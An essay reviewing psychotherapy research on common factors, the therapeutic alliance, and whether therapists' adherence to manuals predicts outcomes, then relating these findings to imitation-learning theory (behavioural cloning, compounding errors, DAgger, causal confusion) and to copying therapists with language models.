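Many researchers who compare therapies have a stake in one of them. They may have invented it or trained in it, and may unintentionally give it better therapists or test it against a weak version of its rival. Psychologists call this loyalty *researcher allegiance*. In a 1990 meta-analysis of treatments for depression, cognitive therapy beat a mixed group of "verbal" therapies by an effect size of 0.47, but the advantage disappeared when the reviewers adjusted for allegiance.

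Sanders expected to find the same pattern but mostly did not, and the reason is unclear. Trials whose authors clearly favoured one treatment sometimes showed larger gaps between treatments, but this allegiance explained very little of the variation.

Loyalty can also affect how researchers explain a result. Wampold and colleagues cite a trial of marital therapy in which 38% of couples given behavioural therapy were divorced four years later, compared with 3% of those given insight-based therapy. Neil Jacobson, a leading proponent of the behavioural treatment, argued that the comparison was unfair because the insight therapists' manual had allowed them to use sensitive, nonspecific methods that the behavioural manual did not mention. He was thus using common factors to explain an unusually large difference between two therapies. He may have been right. A difference between therapies doesn't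 show that their techniques caused it, because one therapy may be better at building trust.

### Why a tie doesn't identify the cause

Two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount, one by making the kidneys remove more water and the other by slowing the heart. Their equal effect doesn't show that a feature they share, such as the shape of the pill, is responsible. Therapies may also produce the same benefit in different ways, a possibility Sanders calls "many roads to Rome." One might change what a depressed person believes, another might get him out of the house, and both might leave him equally less depressed.

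Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott note in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* that researchers who study therapy sessions have found clear, systematic differences in what therapists of different schools do. It is unclear why these differences have so little effect on outcomes.

Wampold's 1997 meta-analysis found similar outcomes across the therapies it compared. He writes that he has never claimed this proves common factors are responsible, although he thinks it suggests they may be. His case also draws on research about placebos, the therapeutic relationship and differences between therapists.

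Equal averages can also hide differences among therapists. In *Are some therapists more effective when they deliver one type of therapy versus another*, Coyne, Constantino and Gaines (2026) studied 30 therapists who had treated patients with depression using both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. About half got similar results with both, and the other 47% did better with one, by between 0.21 and 0.65. It would be odd for so many therapists to do better with one therapy if the techniques were interchangeable. A possible explanation under the contextual model is that therapists may be more convincing when they deliver the treatment they believe in.

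The argument also assumes that we know what therapies have in common. The shared features usually named are relationship, explanation and hope, but therapies with different vocabularies may also share techniques. Sanders points out that a CBT therapist who gets a client to question a gloomy thought and a psychodynamic therapist who explores what the client expects from the therapist may both be helping the client test expectations against evidence. Likewise, clients may face emotions they have been avoiding in EMDR and in exercises where they speak to an empty chair.

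If every successful therapy works by getting people to test their fears, someone who imitates therapy by listening warmly and offering a plausible theory might still leave out the part that works, even though all the therapies share it.

### Patients who get on with their therapist do better

The most studied common factor is the *alliance*, which consists of the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. In 2018 Christoph Flückiger and his colleagues combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. *Psychotherapy Works* reports that they found a correlation of *r* = 0.278 between alliance and outcome, with a confidence interval of 0.256 to 0.299.

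A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together in perfect step. We can convert this one to an effect size:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.556 / 0.961 ≈ 0.58

If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of other patients.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.077, so psychologists say that the alliance "explains" about 8% of the variance in outcomes. They often contrast this with the choice of therapy, which explains less than 1%. But these percentages describe why some patients do better than others, not how much of the benefit each factor causes. If every therapist were equally warm, warmth would explain none of the variance, even if it produced the whole benefit.

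The same confusion surrounds a famous pie chart by the psychologist Michael Lambert, which attributes 40% of improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation and 15% to technique. *Psykoterapi og problematiske kakediagrammer* (2026), a Norwegian article on such charts, investigates the source of the numbers and reports that it is hard to see how Lambert calculated them.

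It is also hard to tell whether a good alliance causes improvement. Patients who are already getting better may come to like their therapist more. People who trust others easily may form good alliances and also recover faster with any therapist. Most of the studies measured the alliance only once during therapy, so they can't show whether the alliance or the improvement came first.

Differences between therapists provide a partial answer. Therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. A trusting nature could explain one patient's good alliance, but it is a less convincing explanation for a therapist's whole caseload, which usually includes a mixture of people. However, therapists who are good at building alliances may also have other skills that improve their results.

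*Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* adds that *instrumental variable* analyses have confirmed the link. These rely on finding a factor that changes the alliance and can affect the outcome only through it. If outcomes change along with this factor, the alliance is the likely cause. But researchers can rarely be sure that the factor doesn't affect outcomes in some other way. Random assignment avoids this problem, but researchers can't assign patients to have a good relationship, only to people who are likely to offer one.

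### Professors as therapists

In the 1970s, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley compared experienced psychotherapists with college professors who had no training in therapy. The therapists treated 15 college students, most of whom had problems with depression or anxiety. The professors, chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships, saw a similar group of students. Strupp and Hadley expected the therapists' technical skills to give them an advantage, but they reported in 1979 that the professors' students had improved just as much on average.

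This study was far too small to prove that training adds nothing to kindness, though many people have taken it as proof. By the formula for dismantling trials, a study with 15 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least 2.80 × √(2/15), or about 1.0. The professionals could have been considerably better without the study detecting it. Individual results also varied widely within both groups, and Strupp later returned to the data to correct what he saw as misunderstandings of the findings.

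Other comparisons support the same conclusion, however. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome* describes a 1979 review of more than 40 studies, whose author concluded that helpers without professional training did at least as well as professionals. These studies count against the idea that only a trained therapist can help. They are weaker evidence that technique is useless, because untrained helpers may well use similar techniques, such as when a professor encourages a lonely student to ring a friend.

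### Placebo therapy

Another approach is to give some patients a sham therapy, in which they meet a therapist but don't receive the technique that is supposed to work. Early versions were often obviously inferior. Patients might have fewer or shorter sessions, or the therapist might not be allowed to discuss their problems.

In 2003 Thomas Baskin, Wampold and two colleagues compared placebo therapies that matched the real treatment in features such as the number and length of sessions and the therapists' training with placebos that did not. Real therapies beat the unmatched placebos by about 0.47, but beat the matched ones by only about 0.15. Most of the apparent advantage of real therapy therefore disappeared when the placebo had the same structure.

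Sanders describes a similar pattern in a 2018 meta-analysis of mindfulness treatments, which train people to pay attention to their present experience. At the end of treatment, mindfulness did better than nonspecific control activities (effect size 0.35) and other bona fide therapies (0.23), but no better than treatments with an established evidence base. If patients improved only because someone was paying attention to them, the established treatments should have been no harder to beat than the control activities.

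The remaining advantage of 0.15 over matched placebos could come from the techniques, or it could arise because therapists usually know when they are delivering a sham. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel, who include the therapist's belief in a treatment among the conditions that make it effective. The comparison could also understate the techniques' contribution, because the more closely a placebo resembles therapy, the more likely it is to contain an active ingredient. For example, a patient who spends twelve hours telling a sympathetic person about her fears is also facing them.

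### Warmth by random assignment

Kaptchuk and colleagues' acupuncture trial avoids some of these difficulties. The researchers randomly assigned patients to the warm practitioner, so the result is unlikely to be due to some patients being more trusting, or to patients warming to the practitioner after improving. The same four acupuncturists could act in either manner, so the result does not depend on some being nicer than others. The researchers also banned relaxation, counselling and CBT techniques from the warm conversations.

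Kaptchuk and colleagues found that 37% of patients in the warm group reported moderate or substantial improvement after three weeks, compared with 20% in the brisk group and 3% on the waiting list. The pattern was similar after six weeks. *Influence of the patient-practitioner interaction context on acupuncture outcomes in functional dyspepsia* mentions a trial in which longer visits to a practitioner also led to greater improvement in reflux patients' symptoms.

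The warm script used two of Wampold's pathways, relationship and expectation. The acupuncturists told patients that they had "much positive experience" treating the illness and looked forward to showing that acupuncture worked. By the sixth week, 84% of the warm group believed they were getting real acupuncture, compared with 56% of the brisk group. The difference in belief had been small at three weeks, when the benefit was already clear, so belief in the needles probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

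The trial's patients had irritable bowel syndrome and were not in psychotherapy, so it does not show how much of psychotherapy's benefit comes from the therapist's manner, or whether warmth alone would help someone with severe depression.

### Two predictions about an imitator

If warmth and a credible ritual produce the benefit of therapy, an imitation may easily succeed. Kaptchuk's acupuncturists were following a script. An explanation of the client's trouble has to be believable but may not have to be true. Several of the conditions that Wampold and Imel list concern whether the client believes that the explanation makes sense, that the therapist understands her, and that the therapist has the expertise to help. A good performance could produce all of these beliefs. An imitator that kept to one script should then do nearly as well as one that thought hard about each client, and replacing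 the script with an equally convincing one should make little difference.

If therapy depends on a real relationship and on judgement about the particular client, a transcript omits what makes it work. *Effectiveness of a Novel Web-Based Intervention to Enhance Therapeutic Relationships* describes the real relationship in Wampold's model as one of mutual genuineness, and a transcript cannot show whether the therapist meant what she said. It can show that she asked about the friend's silence, but not what she had noticed about the client that made this the right question. An imitator that had learned only from her words might do well until a client needed a different question, like the trainee who had learned only the pattern of moves.

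## Do patients do better when therapists follow the manual?

A *treatment manual* specifies in writing how to carry out a psychotherapy, including which techniques to use, when to use them and often what to avoid. If those techniques are what helps patients, patients should do better when their therapists follow the manual closely.

In studies of adults, patients do hardly any better when therapists follow the manual more closely. Therapists rated more skilful by observers get slightly better results, but even that link may disappear once researchers allow for other differences between therapists. These findings are weaker evidence against the techniques than they seem, because good therapists use a technique more with the patients who need it, which can hide its effect even if it works.

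### What observers score

*Adherence* is how closely a therapist follows the manual, and *competence* is how skilfully and appropriately she does so. Observers usually rate both from recordings of sessions. For *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), Bergvall, Linde and colleagues wrote an adherence scale for CBT and used it in two Stockholm clinics. Observers listened to each patient's fifth session and rated, from 0 to 4, how far the therapist had done things such as set an agenda, follow up homework and look for alternative beliefs.

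On a scale that rates whether therapists follow the manual, a therapist who asks a client what else could explain a friend's silence gets credit for looking for alternatives, whether the friend is working night shifts or has dropped the client. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) point out in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* that a therapist can deliver a treatment woodenly and still adhere to it perfectly.

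Competence ratings are supposed to measure the difference. The best-known scale for CBT is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), also called the Cognitive Therapy Scale. An observer scores the session from 0 to 6 on each of eleven items, for a maximum of 66, and researchers often treat 40 as a pass. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* lists feedback, understanding, collaboration, focus on cognition and strategy for change among the things observers look for. About half the items could apply to almost any therapy, and the rest are specific to CBT.

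The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) records an expert's opinion of a therapy session, not whether the patient gets better. Raters scoring the strategy for change are instructed to judge its quality and ignore whether any change occurred. This is sensible, because a score that already included improvement couldn't be used to predict it. Researchers now score language models on the same scale, so it matters whether high scores predict improvement in patients.

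### What the reviews found

The table shows how strongly adherence and competence correlated with better outcomes in four meta-analyses. An asterisk marks correlations that were statistically distinguishable from zero. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) is the most recent and also summarises the earlier ones. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covers therapy for children and adolescents.

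| Review | Therapies | Adherence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, 2010 | Mixed, mostly adults | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, 2014 | CBT only | Not significant | 0.24* |
| Collyer and colleagues | Mixed, young people | 0.10* | 0.03 |
| Power and colleagues, studies that ignored shared therapists | Mixed, adults | 0.06 | 0.17* |
| Power and colleagues, studies that allowed for shared therapists | Mixed, adults | 0.04 | 0.03 |

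Webb's team also found that competence predicted outcomes less well in studies that adjusted for the alliance, so part of what raters call skill may be a good relationship. Zarafonitis-Müller's team had only seven studies, but their correlation for competence rose to 0.38 when they looked at depression alone.

The results for young people show the opposite pattern, with a small link between adherence and outcomes but none for competence. Many of those studies tested family therapies for offending or behaviour problems, which may work differently from CBT for a depressed adult. Adherence explained just under 1% of the variance in outcomes, and Collyer and colleagues calculate that severe *publication bias*, where studies with disappointing results go unpublished, could reverse the direction of the link.

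The correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome is also small. About 55% of patients whose therapists score above average for competence have an above-average outcome, compared with 59% of patients with an above-average alliance.

Power and colleagues suggest that later reviewers found a stronger link than Webb's team did because measurement improved. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s had no validated measure of adherence or competence, and counted how often the therapist did something, such as interpreting the patient's feelings towards the therapist. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other variables. Newer studies more often use tested scales, sample sessions at random and have two people rate each one. Many also test treatments designed for a single disorder, where the prescribed techniques are more likely to be the right ones. Power and colleagues also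 found that the link between competence and outcome was strongest in cognitive therapy and negative in emotion-focused therapy.

These correlations may be too low, because researchers choose, train and supervise the therapists in a trial so that nearly all of them follow the manual. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average score was above the minimum for adequate adherence and competence. Such a study can't show how patients do when their therapists score below that minimum.

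Bergvall and colleagues studied therapists in ordinary clinics, who should vary more. The patients improved a good deal, but neither adherence nor competence predicted who improved most. With 85 patients, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.3 or higher, and most of the reviews suggest a smaller one.

### Patients who share a therapist

The last two rows of the table differ because of *clustering*. Several patients in a study usually have the same therapist, and their results tend to be alike. If a researcher treats those results as unrelated, the study appears to contain more information than it does.

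Suppose 100 patients see five therapists, 20 patients each, and differences between therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes. For a question about therapists, such as whether the more competent ones get better results, the number of independent patients this is worth is

100 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 51.

The study is about half as informative as it looks, and its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

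Clustering can also distort the correlation itself. A warm therapist may impress the raters and get good results because of her warmth, even if her technique is ordinary. Models that allow for clustering rely more on comparisons between patients of the same therapist, so differences in warmth between therapists affect the correlation less. In the seven studies that used such models, Power and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between competence and outcome.

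The link may still be real. The confidence interval, −0.15 to 0.21, includes the 0.17 from the other studies. The adjustment may also remove too much. If some therapists are more skilled than others, comparing patients of the same therapist leaves out most of the difference that skill makes.

Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between patient outcomes and *integrity*, which combines adherence, competence and keeping the treatment distinct from other therapies. They take this as evidence that skilled use of a therapy's own techniques helps patients. But the correlation comes from three studies, its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.43, and researchers have defined integrity inconsistently.

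Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, found a much stronger link in a small study that allowed for clustering. Raters watched two sessions for each of 34 patients, treated by 10 therapists. They used a version of the CTRS adapted to this treatment, with items on techniques such as showing patients videos of themselves. The statistical model explained 48% of the variance in overall improvement. Competence was the only significant predictor, and adherence added nothing.

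An estimate that large from 34 patients needs replication. Therapists can also look more competent when their patients are cooperative, and cooperative patients may do better anyway. Ginzburg and colleagues found that ratings of how difficult the patients were did not explain the result, but did not measure the alliance or the patients' motivation.

Bergvall and colleagues tested competence in a role-play with a *standardised patient*, a person trained to play the same patient for every therapist, so that no one could score higher by having an easy patient. About three quarters of the therapists passed. However, the role-play couldn't show how well therapists adapted to their own patients. If skill lies largely in that adaptation, we would expect the role-play to predict patients' outcomes less well.

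### A year of training in one manual

In the second Vanderbilt study, Henry, Strupp and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, spent a year training 16 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists to follow a manual that was new to them. The manual was for a short therapy that focuses on patterns that keep causing a patient trouble with other people, including the therapist. Each therapist treated two patients before the training, one during it and two afterwards.

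After the training, the therapists used more of the prescribed techniques, such as asking open-ended questions and talking about the relationship between patient and therapist. But some of their interpersonal behaviour got worse. Henry and colleagues concluded that making therapists follow a manual may change other parts of the therapy in unexpected and even counterproductive ways.

In a companion paper, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) examined which therapists changed and why. One unwelcome change was a rise in *complex communications*, in which a therapist sends two messages at once, such as an offer of help that is also a criticism. The therapists made more of these remarks mainly because they became more active, and the remarks did not increase as a share of what they said. The researchers still thought the rise mattered, because their earlier work suggested that even a few such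 remarks can do damage.

The rise came from therapists who had said they were hostile or neglectful towards themselves. The four who were both self-critical and self-controlling followed the manual most closely. The researchers suspect that such people monitor their own behaviour tightly and fear disapproval, which makes them good at complying. Four therapists are too few to establish this, but if it is right, a high adherence score may partly reflect the therapist's anxiety.

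The result also depended on who taught the manual. The two trainers had written the manual and planned the course together, and each taught half the therapists. In one trainer's groups, the average adherence score rose from 113 to 181, while in the other's it rose only from 113 to 125. The first trainer set specific tasks, stopped the tape to ask therapists what they had been thinking, and told them exactly what they had done well. The second treated them as fellow experts and discussed the patients in broader terms. The same manual produced very different behaviour because the therapists needed much more than the text to learn what it meant.

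The study had no comparison group of untrained therapists, so some of the changes may have had other causes. The extra adherence also did not clearly help patients. Bein, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy*, found that patients treated after the training did no better by the end of therapy than those treated before it. A review of the later cases suggested that most of the therapists had still not mastered the treatment, so the comparison does not show how patients do when therapists follow the manual skillfully.

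### Pressing harder when the alliance is strained

In 1996 Louis Castonguay and his colleagues published a study of 30 depressed patients in cognitive therapy. Patients improved more when they had a good alliance with their therapist. They improved less when the therapist concentrated on how distorted thoughts were causing their symptoms, although this is a central technique of the treatment.

The researchers then looked at sessions in which the alliance was strained. When patients objected to the treatment or doubted its explanation of their trouble, some therapists argued for the explanation or treated the objection as another distorted thought. An observer would have counted this as more adherence because the therapists were using a prescribed technique, but the patients needed them to stop and listen.

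The study was small, and it can't show that pressing the technique caused the poor results. Patients who weren't improving may instead have lost faith in the treatment, and their therapists may then have defended it. But other researchers have found similar patterns. Collyer and colleagues cite evidence that strong adherence is associated with worse outcomes when the alliance is poor, and a study in which adherence predicted worse outcomes only among patients with little motivation.

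### How a useful technique can fail to predict improvement

Stiles and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak correlations. Therapists are *responsive*, meaning they adjust what they do to the patient's changing state and needs. If they do this well, each patient gets as much of a technique as they need, so the amount no longer predicts who does best.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a patient's outcome depends on how severe the problem is and on the dose of some technique:

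outcome = 10 − severity + dose

Higher scores are better, and each unit of the technique adds one point. Three patients have severities of 2, 4 and 6, and their therapists match the dose to the severity.

| Severity | Dose | Outcome | Outcome without the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The patients would have scored 8, 6 and 4 without the technique, but every patient scores 10 with it. The dose therefore does not predict the outcome, and a researcher who looked only at the doses and outcomes might wrongly conclude that the technique was useless.

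The correlation can even be negative. If therapists give each patient only half the dose they need, the doses are 1, 2 and 3 and the outcomes are 9, 8 and 7. The patients who get the most of the technique do worst, even though it helps all of them. Castonguay's result could have arisen this way if therapists spent the most time on distorted thoughts with the patients who were hardest to help.

If researchers instead assigned the doses at random, severity would be the same on average at each dose. Patients given doses of 2, 4 and 6 would then average 8, 10 and 12, revealing the effect, so a dismantling study is a better test of an active ingredient than a correlation with adherence.

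Responsive therapists can also make a technique's effect harder to detect in experiments. Stiles and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers had to question mothers about their children in one of four contrasting styles. The mothers disclosed very similar amounts of information and feeling in all four, because they and the interviewers adjusted to the restrictions. Likewise, if researchers forbid a therapist to use one technique, the therapist may use another more. The RESiLIENT app used fixed lessons, so no therapist could compensate in this way.

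There is some evidence that therapists match treatment to patient. In one study that Stiles and colleagues cite, therapists following manuals tended to focus more on emotions and relationships when patients were overinvolved with other people, and more on thoughts and behaviour when patients kept their distance from others. Both kinds of patient did about equally well.

Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, measured flexibility more directly. Observers rated the use of psychodynamic techniques in three sessions for each of 70 clients, who were treated by 28 trainee therapists. A client's average rating did not significantly predict improvement, but the amount it varied between sessions did. This variation accounted for about 10% of the variance in outcomes after the researchers controlled for the therapeutic alliance and differences between therapists. It may reflect therapists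 adjusting to their clients, but ratings from three sessions can't show whether the adjustments came at the right moments.

The responsiveness argument is weak because it can fit any correlation, positive, zero or negative. It shows that a technique could matter despite a null result, but gives no reason to think that a particular technique does. Stiles and colleagues accept that other kinds of research are needed to show that a technique matters. The argument also depends on therapists being good at judging what each patient needs, and many may not be.

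Raters can't score competence or the alliance without considering whether what the therapist did suited the patient, which helps to explain why both tend to predict outcomes in adults better than adherence does. In alliance questionnaires, patients rate statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on" (quoted in Flückiger et al., 2018). In Ginzburg and colleagues' study, the items that predicted improvement included choosing appropriate strategies and pacing the session well.

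A manual can include instructions to be responsive. Beck's manual for cognitive therapy advises therapists to fit their approach to the patient and to expect some trial and error. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy discusses a more precise instruction, in which CBT therapists learned to switch to motivational interviewing, a more supportive and less directive style, whenever a patient resisted. The article suggests that teaching everyone this rule may have narrowed the gap between naturally good therapists and the rest. Stiles and colleagues doubt that such rules can achieve much, because people in conversation respond to many things at once, some within a fraction of a second.

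### What a good score certifies

A good adherence score can show that a patient received a recognisable version of the treatment. If patients in a CBT trial don't improve, the reason may be that they never got CBT, so researchers need to know this. A good competence score means that experts also thought the therapist delivered the treatment well.

Very low scores may also be a useful warning. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study in which the most competent tenth of CBT therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst, although outcomes did not rise steadily with competence. Collyer and colleagues mention a review suggesting that programmes gain little from closer adherence once staff carry out 60% to 80% of what is prescribed. Training a therapist or a model to raise an already good score may therefore not help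 patients any more.

A fidelity score doesn't show whether the patient benefited, or whether the techniques were the reason. A test of how a therapist handles difficult people may be more informative. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (Anderson, Crowley and colleagues, 2015) found that therapists' interpersonal skill affected their clients' results, but their training as therapists made almost no difference. A CBT examiner could test for responsiveness by giving a therapist two clients who each say a friend has dropped them. One friend is just working night shifts, and the other really has ended the friendship. The examiner would see whether the therapist treats the two clients differently.

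## When does copying an expert without knowing the reasons succeed?

A therapist might pass a test like that because she understands why a true belief calls for a different response from a false one. She might also pass by copying a colleague who had treated clients with both kinds of belief, without knowing what the colleague was reacting to. Engineers who build machines that learn from demonstrations have studied when this sort of copying works, and have proved some of their results mathematically.

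Copying an expert tends to work when the learner can see what the expert is responding to and keeps facing situations like those in the recorded examples. It can fail when the learner's own mistakes lead to situations the examples don't cover, when the learner picks up the wrong cue, or when the expert used information that the examples leave out. Knowing the reasons would help with all three problems. But people's explanations of their own practices are often wrong, and a learner who copies everything may then do better than one who keeps only the steps that make sense.

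### How behavioural cloning works

*Behavioural cloning* means training a system to predict what an expert would do in each recorded situation. Engineers have used it since the 1960s, and more recently for cars, robots and games.

To clone a therapist, we would record many sessions and cut them into pairs, each made up of a situation (everything said so far) and an action (what the therapist said next). We would then take a model that assigns a probability to every possible next action, and adjust its internal numbers until the recorded actions become as probable as possible. This means minimising

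loss = − average of log(probability the model gave the expert's action).

A reply to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. Next we would check the model's predictions on sessions held out of training. Finally, we would let it talk to clients.

The first stage of training a language model works the same way. The situation is a stretch of text, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. The expert can also be a program or another model.

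The loss doesn't depend on whether the client got better. The check on unused sessions is also limited, because the real therapist chose all the earlier replies in them. When the model talks to clients, its own replies influence what they say next. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, success in use depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets, so a low imitation error doesn't guarantee it.

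### Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar places

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from small errors in imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a session has *T* = 50 replies, and a copyist gets a fraction *ε* = 1% of them wrong when we test her on the expert's own sessions. If mistakes had no consequences, she would make *T* × *ε* = 0.5 mistakes per session. But a mistake can produce a situation that never came up in the expert's sessions, and there she may go on making mistakes until the end. The worst case is that all her errors fall on the first reply. An average of 1% over 50 replies leaves room for a 50% chance of getting the first one wrong. Half of her sessions would then go wrong in all 50 replies, or 25 mistakes per session on average. In general,

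extra mistakes ≤ *T*²*ε*,

so the bound is four times as high for a session twice as long.

A learner that trains in the situations its own mistakes create can get a better guarantee, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write as

extra cost ≤ *uTε*.

Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and *u* is the most harm, measured in replies, that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert could repair any slip within about three replies, *u* would be about 3 and the bound would be 3 × 50 × 0.01 = 1.5. But if a slip makes the client walk out, even an expert can't save the session, so *u* may be as large as the number of replies left and the guarantee is no better than before.

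Ross and colleagues get this guarantee with a method called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations, then acts on its own while the researchers record every situation it gets into and ask the expert what he would have done there. They add the answers to the original data, retrain the learner on all of it, and repeat. Clinical supervision can work similarly. In the Vanderbilt study, the trainer whose therapists learned the manual best was the one who repeatedly stopped the tapes of their sessions to discuss what they had done.

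In tests on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, plain cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so there were no examples of what to do right next to one.

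Compounding errors matter less when the learner's actions have little effect on what it sees next. The same team trained systems to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help identify the next letter. Plain cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%, a much smaller gain than in the games.

The squared bound is also only a worst case. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that under some conditions the length of the task need not matter. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that this depends on a suitable loss, such as the logarithmic one above. The loss on a whole session is the sum of the losses on its replies, so a learner with a low total must reproduce entire sessions well. If its sessions depart from the expert's only 1% of the time, it can lose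 at most 1% of what a session is worth, however long the session is.

Foster's result requires a model that can represent how the expert chooses. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that if the model can't, some error remains that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove.

The theoretical results are much worse for robots, whose movements vary continuously. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a simple copy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings, and imitating the expert closely will destabilise one or the other. In a simulation they designed to be hard, copying did better at first than sending the system no commands, but worse in the end.

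More varied demonstrations can prevent this, and so can having the robot commit to several movements at a time; *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both. Conversations are made of words, which are discrete, so the gentler results apply to copying them. Copying them still requires recordings of sessions that went wrong and were put right, which may be missing if people choose only an expert's best sessions as examples.

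### Learning the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two cars that learn to drive from the same recordings. One system sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driving well, but on the road only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on, and the light doesn't come on until it brakes.

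*Causal confusion* is acting on a feature that accompanies the expert's reasons instead of on the reasons themselves. It could easily happen with therapy. If a therapist takes out a worksheet whenever she decides to work on a client's beliefs, the worksheet will be on the table in nearly every recording of that work. Someone who learns from these recordings by imitation might challenge beliefs whenever a worksheet is on the table.

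de Haan and colleagues produced the same problem on purpose in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some clones an extra piece of information, the action taken a moment earlier. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat what they have just done, so the extra information helps to predict their next move. But the clones that had it needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they were better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing.

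The researchers also cite another team's experiment in a realistic driving game. Clones given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than clones without it, but covered a little over half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied too much for the exact ratio to mean much, but judging the clones by their resemblance to the expert would still have favored the worse drivers.

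To find the right cues, someone has to experiment. The expert might or might not be using each of *n* features, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 features. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any chosen combination. They compared combinations by letting the network act and recording its score, or by asking the expert about the situations where the combinations disagreed most. They used a simple statistical model to estimate how much each feature helped, so they didn't have to try every combination.

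In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the features the expert really used. Asking the expert also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger. In the Atari games, trial runs worked but asking the expert didn't. The researchers suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. Therapy has the same difficulty, since experts' ratings of a session only weakly predict whether the patient improves. Trial runs would measure improvement directly, but a bad one could harm a patient, which isn't a risk in Pong.

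Researchers can find some misleading cues without either method. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the starting conditions of the demonstrations and checked which observations and actions changed with them. They then hid the observations that showed no such connection to the expert's actions. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert relies on, but they tested it only on two simple simulated systems.

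Another solution is for the expert to point out what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), ten students taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach by demonstration alone, and another five in which they could also attach markers to the important objects and name them aloud. The researchers then trained the robot on about seven minutes of each kind of teaching. It succeeded in more than 77% of tests when trained with markers and speech, compared with about 40% when trained only to copy the demonstrations, even though it had 13 demonstrations in the first case and 15 in the second.

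That is a large gain from a little explanation, although the study had few participants and most had worked with robots before. The students also knew which objects mattered. Dai and colleagues warn that in harder tasks a teacher might forget an important object or name an irrelevant one. A therapist trying to explain why she spoke when she did may well make both mistakes.

### The expert sees something the learner can't

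Even a perfect copy of an expert's behaviour can be useless. Suppose a therapist can tell from a client's face and voice whether he is composed. She challenges his thinking if he is and supports him if he isn't. Clients are composed half the time. A fitting move scores +1 and an unfitting one −1. The therapist always makes the fitting move, so she averages +1.

A copyist learns from a record that lists only a therapist's moves. Like her, he challenges clients half the time and supports them half the time, but he doesn't know which clients to challenge and which to support.

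| Client | Copyist's move | Share of cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | Challenge | ¼ | +1 |
| Composed | Support | ¼ | −1 |
| Not composed | Challenge | ¼ | −1 |
| Not composed | Support | ¼ | +1 |

The imitator averages 0. More recordings won't help, because he has already learned everything they contain. Changing how often he challenges clients won't help either. If he challenges with probability *p*, he averages 2*p* − 1 with composed clients and 1 − 2*p* with the others, which cancel out for any *p*. The therapist is good because she responds to each client, which a count of her moves doesn't capture.

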